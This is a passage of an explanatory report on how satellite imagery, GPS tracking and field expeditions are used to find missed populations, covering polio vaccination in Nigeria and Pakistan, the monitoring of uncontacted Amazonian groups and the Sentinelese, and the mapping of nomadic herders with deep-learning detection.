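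At the end of the fourth day, supervisors received a list of missed settlements, such as towns where teams had entered fewer than half the squares. Teams returned to these settlements on the fifth day. Tracking began with a pilot in late 2012 and by 2015 covered 80 local government areas (districts) in each campaign.

Kano State, the centre of Nigeria's polio epidemic, improved the most. The number of settlements missed in three consecutive campaigns fell from 1,298 in 2014 to 165 in 2015. Measured vaccination coverage rose from 60% or less in 2011 to about 83% in 2013 and 89% in 2014. The real improvement was probably larger, because the 2011 surveys left out the unmapped settlements.

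Field workers also used tablets nicknamed "Hamlet Busters", which contained satellite images and settlement locations, to look for places that campaigns kept missing. Vouillamoz reports that the workers vaccinated hundreds of children who had never had a dose. This is the most direct evidence that the images showed inhabited places the programme had missed.

Some of the gains came without images, from a household-by-household revision of microplans in Kano between September 2013 and April 2014. The revision raised the number of listed settlements by 38% and cut the number of target households by 30%, so the old lists had missed settlements and overcounted households. Census projections, by contrast, were too low. Borowitz and colleagues describe a satellite-based estimate for the Kano metropolitan area that exceeded the projection by more than a million people. The built-up area there had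 grown by 4.37% a year from 2006 to 2014, while the projections assumed population growth of 2.1%.

### Counting people in insurgent-held Borno

Nigeria seemed to have eliminated wild polio by 2015. In August and September 2016, health workers found four cases among children who had left areas of Borno State controlled by Boko Haram insurgents. The closest known relative of the virus dated from 2011, so the virus had spread undetected for about five years. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* reports that vaccinators could not reach 60% of Borno's settlements at the height of the insurgency in 2015. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023), many people in the programme had believed that the remaining population was too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating.

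Higgins and colleagues, who recognised abandoned villages by their overgrown courtyards, also estimated how many people remained. They compared images from before and after attacks and judged how much of each settlement was still standing, in steps of 25%. Burnt houses were often easy to recognise because their roofs were gone and the interior walls were visible. They then took the tracking system's earlier population estimate for each settlement, set it to zero if the place was abandoned, and otherwise multiplied it by the share still standing. A village with an earlier estimate of 200 young children and half its buildings intact would count as 100.

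By this method, Borno had about 1.1 million children under five at the end of 2016, of whom 337,411 lived in settlements that no tracked vaccinator had visited since the outbreak response began. A year later the number had fallen to 157,256. Visits to new places, some led by soldiers, accounted for about 127,000 of the decrease. Higgins and colleagues attributed the other 53,000 to families who had fled to accessible areas, but acknowledged that some may have gone to other inaccessible places.

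The images helped planners direct dangerous journeys to inhabited settlements. In the first round of military-led visits, planned without the image analysis, 64% of the settlements were empty. In the second round, planners began to favour places that looked inhabited, and 32% were empty. Skipping every village that looked abandoned would still have missed some people, because 18% of such villages in the ground check described earlier were inhabited.

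The population estimates are rougher than the judgements about individual villages. The method can't detect displaced families who move into existing houses, and it carries over any error in the earlier estimates. The work took four analysts several months, mainly because they had to wait for new images.

In early 2021, Forbi and colleagues asked health workers which districts of Borno and neighbouring Yobe had been accessible in each quarter since 2010, and compared their answers with the imagery. In Borno, the six districts where the images showed a stable population had been fully accessible, while 18 districts that had lost many people had been mostly or wholly closed. This supports the imagery at district level, but it doesn't test analysts' judgements about particular villages, and the staff were recalling events up to ten years old.

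They also give a higher figure for December 2016, about 468,800 young children trapped in inaccessible areas. The definitions may differ, since a child could live in an inaccessible area that vaccinators had visited at least once. Later estimates were lower. *Conclusions of the African Regional GIS Summit (2019)* gives 102,000 unreached children in May 2018 and 71,000 at a later date.

Nigeria found no wild polio after 2016, and in August 2020 an independent commission certified that the virus had stopped circulating in the African region. The absence of wild polio is modest evidence that no large unvaccinated population remained undetected, because the virus could have persisted there and would probably have spread again. A few isolated families could still have been missed, because they would be too few to sustain the virus.

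### Mapping and missed children in Pakistan

Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild polio has never stopped circulating. Pakistan's cases fell from 147 in 2019 to one in 2021 and then rose to 74 in 2024, according to ISID's *Pakistan’s Polio Eradication Programme* (2025). There were 31 cases in 2025. Eleven had been reported in 2026 by 30 November, according to Khan's *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district* (2026). Nine of them were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border.

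Pakistan has been slower than Nigeria to replace its hand-drawn maps. Polio teams draw a map for each union council, the lowest tier of local government. In early 2025, *Polio Eradication in Pakistan* described these maps as low in quality and lacking information about hard-to-reach areas. *Challenges in Polio* (2024), drawing on 17 interviews with officials and field staff in 2022, reports that older workers struggled to update the maps and that campaigns missed households as a result. District officers are supposed to check 20% of the plans in the field, which would mean about 38 union councils in Rawalpindi. The Express Tribune reports that the Survey of Pakistan, the national mapping agency, has agreed to produce better maps, starting with six districts in northern Sindh.

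Tracking has spread faster. Rayn Group's *Mapping the Unseen* describes a system, adapted from those used in other countries, that has tracked more than 69,000 workers in 42 districts over 22 campaigns. The system identified more than 15,800 zones that were "unvaccinated or completely unmapped", 61 large areas that no team had claimed, and 985 places where boundaries did not match. Rayn Group is a contractor writing about its own work, and its count of zones combines places missing from the maps with places that teams had not visited.

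Tracking data alone can't show whether an unvisited area is a missed village or an empty field. According to Dawn's *How Pakistan turned around its vaccination programme using technology*, technicians in Punjab laid vaccinators' GPS points over satellite images but still had difficulty identifying pockets of population in the countryside, because the most recent census was from 1998.

*Geospatial Science Optimizes Polio Eradication Efforts* (2022), by the American health agency ATSDR, notes that existing polio plans also leave out houses that health workers can't reach. In a project in Central Asia, the agency and its partners compared building outlines from software with outlines drawn by volunteers. The software was more accurate and faster but cost more, and field teams still had to check both sets.

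In Karachi, planners located houses with unvaccinated children by combining existing health records, without using any images. In four months, teams using the resulting microplans vaccinated 3,854 children who had never had a dose, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Combining health datasets is helping polio vaccination efforts in Pakistan*.

Incomplete maps were only a small part of the problems that independent advisers to the programme found in Pakistan in June 2025. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Report of the Eighteenth Meeting of the Technical Advisory Group* (2025) lists six milestones due by that month, none of which Pakistan had reached. In southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the source of 41% of the country's cases since 2018, some union councils were closed to house-to-house vaccination. Where vaccinators could work freely, the advisers saw "no real excuse"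 for poor campaigns. They also called for checks on microplans and more attention to migrants.

The virus also persisted in Lahore and Karachi, two of the easiest settlements in Pakistan to detect. The advisers called the quality of Lahore's campaigns unacceptably low. Travelers also carry the virus far from where it persists. For example, a child in Diamer, in the mountainous far north, caught a strain linked to Karachi, in the south.

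Pakistan's national campaigns now miss a small share of the children they aim to vaccinate. The last campaign of 2025 missed 800,000 out of about 45 million, according to Dawn's *Decline in polio cases in Pakistan during 2025*. The April 2026 campaign missed about 300,000, according to Asia News Network's *About 300,000 children missed during Pakistan’s 2nd nationwide polio campaign in 2026* (2026). Both figures are measured against a target, so they can't include children planners did not know about. Militants repeatedly attacked vaccinators in 2025, according to Associated Press' *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025* (2025).

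### Unmapped places and unreached places

A child can go unvaccinated for many reasons, and satellite images help with only some of them.

| Why vaccinators miss a child | Example | What images and maps can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has listed the settlement | Over 3,000 settlements in northern Nigeria | Show that it exists |
| No team is responsible for the area | 61 unclaimed areas in Pakistan | Show the gap between teams |
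| Teams can't go there safely | Borno, southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Help estimate how many children live there |
| The team skips the settlement | Settlements that tracking listed as missed | Show the omission, with GPS tracking |
| The family has moved | Migrants in Pakistan | Little, unless the images are recent |
| Parents refuse, or the child is out | Nigeria and Pakistan | Nothing |

In Nigeria's Zamfara State, the number of mapped settlements that vaccination teams missed rose from 1,239 in 2014 to 3,799 in 2015. Touray and colleagues attribute this mainly to insecurity. They also note that children in a visited settlement may go unvaccinated because parents refuse, children are away or teams do a poor job. Some Nigerian vaccinators threw doses away and recorded them as given, or inked the fingers of unvaccinated children to mark them as vaccinated. The Pakistani advisers' list of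 acronyms also includes one for "fake finger marking".

Recent evidence from northern Nigeria distinguishes more clearly between mapping settlements and vaccinating the people in them. Wild polio has gone, but a form descended from the weakened live virus in oral vaccine still circulates there. The weakened virus can regain the ability to paralyse as it spreads among poorly immunised people. *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs* (Shehu, Metiboba and colleagues, 2026) examined nine vaccination campaigns in the four states where this form has been hardest to stop. Between 92% and almost 100% of the settlements on the official list had coordinates, yet transmission continued.

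Campaigns that tracked more settlements tended to vaccinate more children, with a correlation of 0.56 across all four states. Within states, the correlation ranged from 0.54 in Kebbi to −0.38 in Zamfara, possibly because the additional settlements in Zamfara were smaller, more remote or less secure. Shehu and colleagues work for eHealth Africa, which manages the settlement list, but they do not claim that better mapping caused better vaccination. They add that a fixed list may not fully capture nomads. The percentages leave out any settlement missing from the list.

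How many people live in mapped settlements is less certain than where the settlements are. In Katsina, teams reported 17.5 million vaccinations over the study period against a combined target of 9.8 million. Shehu and colleagues attribute such results mainly to population estimates that were too low, though inflated reports could also contribute.

### How much of the decline maps explain

Wild polio cases in Nigeria fell from 122 in 2012 to 53 in 2013 and 6 in 2014, as the new maps and tracking came into use. People close to the work give the maps much of the credit, and a health agency official quoted by GRID3 calls the use of mapping data in vaccination planning "the number one game changer". But the government also set up an emergency operations centre, recruited local volunteers to persuade parents and sent mobile health teams to remote settlements. More than half of the fall came in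 2013, before all eight states had their maps.

Borowitz and colleagues estimated the net benefit of the satellite data at $46.0 million to $153.9 million, from stopping transmission one year sooner. The maps and population estimates cost about $5.75 million, including $1.5 million for images. Given their cost figures, the range implies that the satellite data raised the chance of stopping polio in 2014 by roughly 30 to 90 percentage points.

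That range is wide mostly because of an assumption about how many children the programme would have reached without the data. The calculation multiplies the measured coverage by the estimated number of young children in Kano, which was 2.45 million from the census and 2.68 million from satellite data. If the satellite estimate is right, stopping transmission required vaccinating 80% of 2.68 million children, or about 2.14 million. A campaign based on the census would have vaccinated only 1.47 million if coverage had stayed at the 2011 level of 60%, but 2.18 million, just enough, if other reforms had raised coverage to 89% anyway.

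The calculation also treats success in Kano as success for the whole country, although the virus survived in Borno. And it assumes that underestimating the population reduces the number of children vaccinated by the same proportion, which would be true if teams ran out of vaccine but not if they carried spare doses. One of the calculation's four contributors worked for the Gates Foundation, which had helped pay for the mapping.

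Pakistan's polio cases fell to one in 2021 while teams were still drawing maps by hand, although the fall did not last. This is a reason not to infer too much from the timing of Nigeria's decline. Maps probably helped most near the end of Nigeria's campaign, when the remaining unvaccinated children were concentrated in places that planners had overlooked. However much of the decline they explain, the 3,000 added settlements show that images can reveal inhabited places missing from official plans.

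## Monitoring of uncontacted peoples by satellite and aircraft

Visiting an uncontacted group to check a map could kill many of its members, so governments, researchers and neighbouring communities monitor these groups from a distance. Satellites can track some of them from year to year, mainly by their garden clearings, but miss others completely.

### Who watches, and why from a distance

Brazil has more known uncontacted groups than any other country, and its government monitors them more closely than most governments do. Funai, the Indigenous affairs agency, does this work. Until 1987 it sent out teams to draw isolated groups into contact, and epidemics often followed. New rules that year established that finding a group does not oblige the state to contact it. Katukina, who is Indigenous and worked for Funai in the field for years, describes the system that followed in *Entre monitoramento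 terrestre e metodologias geoespaciais* (2023). Regional teams called protection fronts patrol the territories from permanent bases, looking for signs of uncontacted people and of intruders.

Disease is the main reason to avoid contact with these peoples. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by Survival International, a British group that campaigns for Indigenous rights, puts the typical death rate from disease among newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon at more than 80%. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should We Use Satellites to Keep an Eye on Remote Amazonian Tribes?* gives a lower figure of up to half a group in some outbreaks.

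Indigenous organisations do much of the daily monitoring. In Brazil's Javari Valley, an alliance of these organisations has run its own surveillance team since 2020. In the Araribóia territory, Guajajara forest guardians patrol land they share with uncontacted Awá people and fly drones over it to look for illegal logging camps. At an April 2026 meeting held by Centro de Trabalho Indigenista, a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, representatives of five peoples learned to combine traditional knowledge with forest-monitoring tools. Most of this work targets intruders, so uncontacted people benefit without anyone having to locate them.

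The anthropologist Robert Walker and his colleagues buy commercial satellite images of villages and measure the gardens and houses to learn whether the people are thriving. The Brazilian and Peruvian governments also use satellite images but do not publish the findings, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*. The published studies may therefore understate what governments know.

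### How a report becomes a confirmed group

A record usually begins with a report from someone nearby, often an Indigenous neighbour who has found footprints or an abandoned shelter. Funai registers the report and, when it has the staff, sends a team to look for evidence. Gonçalves (2025), in *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*, lists what counts as evidence: huts, gardens, tools, footprints, sightings and, with luck, photographs. Judging it takes long experience, because hunters and animals also break branches and leave tracks. Katukina found that the teams' reports had no common standard for recording traces or dating shelters, and writes that they leave out much of what the best trackers know.

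In December 2025 Funai had 115 groups on its register, of which it had confirmed 29 and was still analysing 86. According to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, two organisations that defend isolated peoples calculated in about early 2022 that Funai's teams had confirmed only five of more than 80 records under investigation since 2010. At that pace, confirming the remaining 86 would take about 200 years.

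Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 187 of them in the Amazon. It counts 124 in Brazil, though Gonçalves gives the organisation's figure as 115, apparently confusing it with Funai's. Its researchers added a group that was not already widely known only if they had well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence that a government had verified.

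Survival International's count of 196 uncontacted peoples and groups mixes the two units because it follows each country's own method of counting. Brazil counts every separate group, so its uncontacted Yanomami count as eight. Peru's Mashco Piro, who live in several groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica, count as one people. A consistent count of groups would therefore be higher. Survival International also has weaker evidence for groups in Suriname, French Guiana, Malaysia and elsewhere, and including them would bring the total to as many as 225.

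In 2000 the same organisation estimated "at least 70" groups. The increase comes mostly from better evidence, so if today's figure is right, the 2000 count included little more than a third of the groups. The number still missing is unknown. The evidence also depends on who collects it. Indonesia does not recognise its uncontacted peoples, and Centro de Trabalho Indigenista reports that Paraguay does not recognise its isolated Ayoreo.

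A group can be registered without being located. By Survival International's count, 88 of Brazil's groups live on Indigenous land that the state at least partly recognises. This land covers 75 million hectares, an average of about 8,500 km² per group, which is roughly the size of Crete.

### Unconfirmed groups and undetected groups

Funai officially confirms a record only after it has sent a team and accepted what the team found, so the 86 unconfirmed records are not necessarily groups that satellites have failed to find. Marco Aurélio Milken Tosta, who coordinates this work at Funai, told Gonçalves that the agency lacks the capacity to work on all its records. He considers the shortage of trained people as serious as the shortage of money, since expeditions spend days on foot in the forest and not every employee can do the work.

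Politics can also delay confirmation. In September 2021 a Funai expedition in the south of Amazonas state found evidence of an unregistered group, including a ceramic utensil. Brasil de Fato reports that experienced staff considered the finds the best in ten years of research in the region, but the official then in charge of locating isolated groups disputed them. Months later, Funai's leadership had still not recognised the group. Fábio Ribeiro, who runs an observatory of isolated peoples, complains that Funai must produce strong evidence before the state protects land for an isolated group, while a statement that nobody lives there is enough to open land for development.

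Satellite images may therefore clearly show an unconfirmed group that farms but fail to show a confirmed one. In 1998, Massaco, in Rondônia state, became the first territory in Brazil to gain full recognition solely for an uncontacted people. Outsiders had not yet seen any of them, and the evidence came from traces on the ground.

No source gives the share of the 196 groups that have been seen in satellite images. When Smithsonian Magazine wrote about Walker's work, he had analysed 29 communities, 27 of them in Brazil. Several belong to the same group, so together they represent less than 15% of the current total. Walker was not trying to cover every group, so satellite images could show a larger share.

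### Two decades of clearings and fires

The most detailed published record covers two farming groups in Brazil. Walker, Flinn and colleagues drew boundaries around the known villages and gardens, then added up the forest loss Landsat had recorded inside them since 2000. For the larger group, Pano speakers in the state of Acre, this came to 6,059 pixels, or 460 hectares. The researchers also collected all 116 satellite fire alerts from the same places. The alerts come in August and September because the villagers burn their clearings at the end of the dry season.

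Years with more clearing also had more fires, with a correlation of 0.83. The gardens, mostly sweet manioc, produce for about three years, so the researchers also compared three-year totals, and the correlation rose to 0.96. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the clearings are landslides or that the fire alerts come from lightning.

Landsat underestimated the area of clearings by 11% on average compared with sharper images, so the true total would be nearer 520 hectares. The 11% is the error in measuring known clearings, not the share of villages that Landsat misses. It does not account for villages outside the boundaries or gardens that no sharp image covered.

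The three-year total of cleared land grew by about 17% a year from 2015 to the end of the record, and the total for fires grew by 14% a year from 2012. The researchers used these starting dates because earlier satellite data were less sensitive, and a longer series would have made improvements in the satellites look like growth in the village.

They interpret the trend as evidence of a growing population, which is probably right, but the population cannot have grown nearly that fast. At 17% a year, the land area doubles in under five years, while Amazonian peoples after contact have typically grown by 3 to 4% a year, doubling in about 20 years. Steel tools probably account for part of the difference, since they make felling trees much faster. Migration may also have contributed. Walker, Hamilton and Groth reported in 2014 that Funai attributed the growth of the largest village in this border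 region to people fleeing from elsewhere. Large-scale migration is unlikely, according to the later study, because the few other groups nearby are small.

Estimating population from cleared land is harder still. In the 2014 study, the isolated villages had about 0.11 hectares of cleared land per person, compared with 1.44 hectares in 71 contacted villages. For one isolated village with 3.8 hectares of clearings, a curve fitted to the contacted villages would predict about 8 people. Funai estimated 60, and reports after members of the group made contact in 2014 gave about the same number.

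Satellites detect far more fires near isolated groups than the groups' gardens could explain. An analysis cited in Eos (2025), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, counted more than 10,000 hot spots between January and September 2024 in 67 Brazilian territories and protected areas with isolated groups. The largest farming group in the satellite study produced 116 hot spots in about two decades. An alert from one of these territories is therefore far more likely to come from a spreading wildfire or an intruder than from an uncontacted group's garden.

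### Groups that leave little or no signature

The same study describes several groups that the satellites followed badly. The figures for the Mashco Piro population come from Survival International.

| Group | Estimated people | Forest cleared | Fire alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pano speakers in Acre, Brazil | 500 to 1,000 | 460 ha since 2000 | 116 |
| Isolated Yanomami, Brazil | under 100 | 64 ha since 2000 | 10 |
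| Small farming village, Peru | under 50 | about 1.3 ha a year to 2015, none since about 2018 | none |
| Txapanawa, before contact in 2014 | about 60 | about 1 ha a year | none |
| Mashco Piro, Peru | about 750 | no gardens | none attributed |

Population size explains little about how easily a group can be tracked. The Mashco Piro may be as numerous as the farmers in Acre, but they live by hunting and gathering, and the study describes them as "nearly impossible to track". More than 100 of them camped near a Peruvian village in 2013, and dozens appeared on a riverbank in 2024. Outsiders knew about both gatherings because the Mashco Piro had come into view.

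The Txapanawa farmed, but they had only one longhouse and moved it every few years after fleeing massacres in Peru. Satellite images from 2006 showed a village that was apparently theirs, but it was overgrown by 2012. An overflight found them at a new site in March 2014, three months before some of them made contact. Forest clearing of one hectare a year is enough to notice at a known site but easy to overlook in a large forest with many natural gaps.

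The small Peruvian village disappears from the satellite record. Its people may have died, joined another group, or moved and begun clearing patches too small for Landsat to detect. The researchers call the trend troubling but cannot tell from the imagery which of these happened.

The villagers may instead have given up gardening, as the Kawahiva of the Rio Pardo did in Brazil's Mato Grosso state. They once had large houses and gardens. According to a 2007 report quoted by Katukina, more than 30 expeditions since 1999 had found no recent garden, and the newest overgrown one was 20 to 25 years old. Loggers, ranchers and land grabbers had been closing in for decades. The Kawahiva became hunter-gatherers who move between temporary shelters, though they still tend a few plants. Monitoring based on clearings would have shown only that their village had disappeared.

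Even the successful search for the missing Yanomami depended partly on luck. The group has lived in four places in 23 years, and all 10 of its fire alerts came from the third, which researchers found in 2016. By the end of the study, the group had built two communal houses with a total of 23 family sections, up from 17 in 2016. The group may therefore be growing, despite reports that gold miners had killed some of its members.

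### Overflights

Aircraft can confirm possible settlements seen in satellite images, and Funai has long used overflights as the standard proof for farming groups. Overflights sometimes find villages that analysts of satellite images miss. In the 2014 comparison of five sites, Walker, Hamilton and Groth matched one site to a village in satellite images, but Funai's aerial photographs of the area showed a village with a different layout. The researchers could not find that village, or others reportedly nearby, in the satellite images.

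The main argument against flights is that they can harm the people below. Katukina, who monitored the isolated Yanomami in 2019 and 2020, writes that this can happen even when crews avoid flying low or close to the houses. He argues that sharp satellite images can replace many flights because they show the houses and gardens and allow measurements that can't be made from a moving plane. Walker and Hamilton recommend against overflights altogether. They argue that satellite images are enough to identify a village and also give better population estimates.

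The argument for replacing overflights with satellites is convincing for villages with gardens. Neither method does much to monitor nomads, so the switch would not change how well they are monitored.

### Expeditions and camera traps

Nearly all the evidence of hunter-gatherers comes from searches on foot. In early 2024 a Funai team covered about 65 km of the Massaco territory in five days. It found shelters, trees from which people had taken honey, signs of hunting and traps set against intruders, according to Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted* (2025). If the team noticed every sign within 25 m on either side, it searched about 3 km², less than 0.1% of the territory. A random search of that size would have had almost no chance of success, but Funai has monitored Massaco for more than 35 years and knows where its inhabitants tend to go. A trail can also reveal people who are many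 kilometres away.

In February 2024, a camera trap photographed nine of the inhabitants, men aged roughly 20 to 40, as they collected machetes and axes that Funai had left in 2021. Mongabay, an environmental news outlet, reports that the men didn't touch the camera, though it was in plain view, and left spiked traps behind them. The camera worked because the tools gave people a reason to come to it. The process was slow, since Funai had to fetch the data and published the pictures only in January 2025.

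In July 2024 another team entered the Kawahiva territory and found utensils, abandoned shelters and footprints, including children's. Satellites could not have detected the children's footprints, which are evidence that the group is growing. *Unpublished images of isolated indigenous people* gives Funai's estimate as 40 to 50 people. The team also found an outsiders' camp in an area the Kawahiva had used heavily, and suspected that the camp had driven them away. An expedition by the Brazilian media company Globo covered more than 100 km of the same territory that year and recorded bows and arrows, according to Brasil 247 (2026).

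Expeditions are infrequent and dangerous. Jair Candor, who leads the work among the Kawahiva, told Brazil Reports that his team makes one or two a year when an area is calm and up to four when intruders are active. In 2020, an arrow shot by uncontacted people in the Uru Eu Wau Wau territory killed Rieli Franciscato, a Funai expert who had spent years protecting them.

| Method | What it shows best | What it misses | Effect on the people |
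|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Gardens, longhouses and when they appeared | Hunter-gatherers, small or short-lived gardens | They do not notice |
| Overflights | Houses, tools, sometimes people | Hunter-gatherers, anyone who hides | Fear, arrows |
| Expeditions | Recent movements, children, diet | Nearly all of the territory | Risk of disease and violence |
| Camera traps | Age and health of individuals | Everyone who does not pass the camera | Little, but someone has to install them |

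Isolated groups sometimes approach outsiders themselves. On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post in the Araribóia territory, asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Funai had already registered the group and had a team monitoring it, so the encounter confirmed what the agency and the Guajajara neighbours knew. It is unclear why the Awá came, though loggers, hunters and ranchers have been encroaching on the territory for decades. In Reuters' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), Funai says it has activated a health plan and is still not seeking contact.

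### The last man of Tanaru

The man of Tanaru, in Rondônia, is the best-known case of outsiders monitoring a single uncontacted person. He was the last known survivor of his people and died in 2022 after living alone for at least 35 years. Funai monitored him for more than two decades. The protection front responsible for his territory also covers Massaco, where the monitoring is mostly on foot.

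This case shows that a field team can keep track of one man for decades without his consent to contact, once it knows which patch of forest he lives in. It does not show that satellites can find one person in a forest. Walker, Flinn and colleagues mention his death as the latest extinction of an Amazonian people but offer no satellite measurements of him or his gardens. The length of time that Funai followed him also does not establish how it first located him.

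### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, is the known home of an uncontacted people whom outsiders call the Sentinelese. The island is about the size of Manhattan, small enough to fit in a single high-resolution satellite scene. The Sentinelese have rejected contact for at least 140 years and shoot arrows at people who come too close.

On 28 December 2004, two days after the Indian Ocean tsunami, an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over North Sentinel Island. The crew photographed a man aiming an arrow at them and saw no sign that the inhabitants had been harmed. They confirmed that people had survived but could not rule out deaths, because forest blocked much of their view.

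The Sentinelese remain isolated even though their location is known. Their own resistance protects them, as does the Indian government's decision to stop seeking contact. Officials made intermittent attempts from the 1960s to the late 1990s, sometimes leaving coconuts and other gifts. Some outsiders have landed on the island despite these protections. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had come to convert them, and in 2025 police arrested a would-be social media influencer after a brief landing.

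### Whether monitoring endangers or intrudes

Critics of remote monitoring fear events like Chau's landing. Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist at Brazil's Goeldi Museum, told Smithsonian Magazine that if anyone can find these villages, nothing stops an unscrupulous television producer from going there. Walker replied that the research is critical because people need to know about the problem and think about solutions, but he conceded that someone might be able to exploit his data.

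Researchers reduce the risk to villages by withholding their locations. Walker, Hamilton and Groth abbreviated the names of their sites, Katukina left the coordinates off his maps, and Survival International describes only broad areas. This protects the villages in each study but does not stop the method from spreading. Walker and Hamilton expected machine learning on satellite data to become the main way to find undiscovered villages, which is useful to both protectors and intruders.

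The risk of publishing a village's location depends on who the intruders are. Loggers, miners and ranchers threaten far more groups than anyone else, but they come for the land and do not need to know where a village is. Missionaries do need to know, so a published location would be a real help to them. Survival International says that they are targeting more than one in six groups, often with good funding and advanced technology.

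A second objection is that watching people who have refused contact is an intrusion. Defenders answer that satellites frighten nobody and carry no disease, unlike the planes and expeditions they could replace. This is a good answer about harm, but people who don't know they are being watched cannot consent to it. Katukina takes the privacy concern seriously but supports the technology if Indigenous people help to run it. He built Hãmugãy, a platform where communities record information about their own territories. Looking for mines and logging roads at the edges of a territory, as the Guajajara do, avoids much of the privacy problem.

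The main argument for monitoring is that governments and companies often deny that uncontacted people exist. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, said that environmentalists had invented them to block oil drilling. Guenter Loebens, of a Catholic missionary council that defends Indigenous rights, told Mongabay that land grabbers use such denials to take territory, and that entire communities in Mato Grosso and Rondônia have disappeared as a result. Proof that a group exists brings protection, but slowly. Brazil declared the limits of the Kawahiva territory in 2016, 17 years after confirming the group, and began marking them on the ground in 2026.

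Expeditions provided the proof in that case, as they did at Massaco, so neither territory supports the use of satellites in particular. The case for satellites is stronger for farming villages and for checking whether protection works. *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* points out that nobody had tested whether Brazil's Indigenous territories protect isolated groups, partly because the groups' exact locations were unknown.

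Population estimates from space may also influence whether outsiders make contact. Walker, Flinn and colleagues argue that a no-contact policy is logically defensible only if the groups can survive in the long term. Their data support the policy for the large population in Acre, but they doubt that most of the smaller, separate groups can last. Survival International holds that isolated peoples have a right to refuse contact whatever their numbers, and that the remedy for a shrinking group is to keep intruders off its land. If the first view prevailed, satellite images of shrinking gardens could be used to argue for contact, even though a group that has stopped clearing forest may, like the Kawahiva, still be alive and raising children.

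## Mapping of pastoral and sea nomads

Nomadic herders are much easier to see from above than hunter-gatherers in a forest, because they live in open country and their animals strip and trample the ground. But they are difficult to map because they keep moving. *Making Pastoralists Count* (Wild, Glowacki and colleagues, 2019) reports that estimates of the number of mobile herders worldwide range from 50 million to 217.5 million. The range is so wide largely because censuses assume that people have a fixed home.

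### Why one map is not enough

Mapmakers often merge a year of satellite images into one composite, for example by taking the median value of each pixel. This removes clouds but also short-lived camps. A site in the tropics typically gets 49 clear views a year, so a camp that stands for three weeks appears in about three of them, and the median shows grassland.

A single image shows a camp only where it stood that day. National counts based on a mosaic of images from different dates can miss some households and include others twice. Willison (2025) describes a project by Monroe Clinton to count every yurt (a round felt tent, also called a ger) visible in Mongolia on Google Maps, using a detection model trained on about 10,000 labelled examples. Google's map combines images from many dates. If a family spends half the year at each of two camps, and the images of the two places have unrelated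 dates, the family has a 50% chance of appearing once, a 25% chance of appearing twice and a 25% chance of not appearing at all.

Each family appears once on average, so the national total could be about right even though the map is wrong about half the families. The errors stop cancelling out if most images come from one season. Gers in a city are simpler to map because many families there stay put. *Poverty mapping in Mongolia with AI-based Ger detection reveals urban slums persist* (2024) used images of Ulaanbaatar, the capital, and the researchers traced 7,305 gers by eye because no ground data existed.

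### Camps checked on the ground

Wild and colleagues tested how well recent 0.5 m imagery can be used to find settlements of the Nyangatom, about 25,000 herders in south-west Ethiopia. They searched more than 5,000 km² by eye in about six hours and marked 225 settlements with 3,099 huts. Nyangatom settlements are easy to recognise because a ring of livestock pens surrounds a cluster of huts. As in Borno, the analysts left out settlements that looked overgrown.

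Field teams then tried to visit 25 of the settlements within four months of the image. They found 20 (80%) inhabited. Residents had left two others within the previous week and two more before that. The teams could not find the remaining settlement, probably because its coordinates were wrong.

In *Conducting epidemiological studies on snakebite in nomadic populations* (2023), Oluoch, Otundo and colleagues merged Sentinel-2 images of Samburu County, Kenya, from mid-August to mid-September 2019 and marked 50,707 homesteads by hand. They sampled 900 of these, in 36 squares of 25 km² each, and visited them between December and March.

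| What the visitors found | Homesteads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Household at the mapped place | 409 | 46.7% |
| Household within 5 km of it | 164 | 18.7% |
| Abandoned or untraceable, so replaced by another | 302 | 34.6% |

The rows add up to 875, and the researchers do not explain the other 25. They found no households in six of the 36 squares.

Movement is only part of the explanation. The visits fell in the dry season, when herders move most often and farthest, but some of the mapped homesteads were probably empty from the start. The researchers assumed eight people per household, so 50,707 homesteads would house about 406,000 people, but the county's estimated population in 2017 was about 320,000. The images were also much coarser than those from Ethiopia, with 10 m pixels instead of 0.5 m. The researchers acknowledge that they could not be sure which structures were inhabited or whether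 all of them were homesteads.

Both teams visited only places already on the map, so neither check measured recall.

The people at a mapped camp may change between visits. Oluoch and colleagues cite a study in Chad in which researchers took digital fingerprints from 933 women in mobile camps. The researchers returned to the same location four times but met only 22 of the women twice.

### Occupied and abandoned camps

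Software can now do most of the searching for settlements. Liu, Maples and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging deep learning models to increase the representation of nomadic pastoralists*, trained neural networks on about 1,000 active settlements in Ethiopia and Kenya. To find out how sharp the images need to be, they blurred 0.5 m images to coarser resolutions and repeated the test on Ethiopian settlements.

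| Resolution | F1 | Precision when recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.957 | 97% |
| 3 m | 0.939 | 84% |
| 5 m | 0.900 | 73% |
| 10 m | 0.828 | 55% |

The results at 3 m are encouraging because images at that resolution are available almost daily. But detection may work less well on real 3 m images than on artificially blurred ones, because real images also have haze and sensor noise.

Liu and colleagues ran their best model over 5,400 km² of Ethiopia's Omo Valley. It reduced 300,000 image tiles to about 1,100 for a person to check, with a precision of 71% at 0.5 m resolution and 61% at 3 m. Recall was 95%, but only for settlements they already knew about. They looked for training examples mainly where settlements were dense, so the model may do worse on a lone camp. They acknowledge that they did no ground check, and they judged from the images alone which settlements were active.

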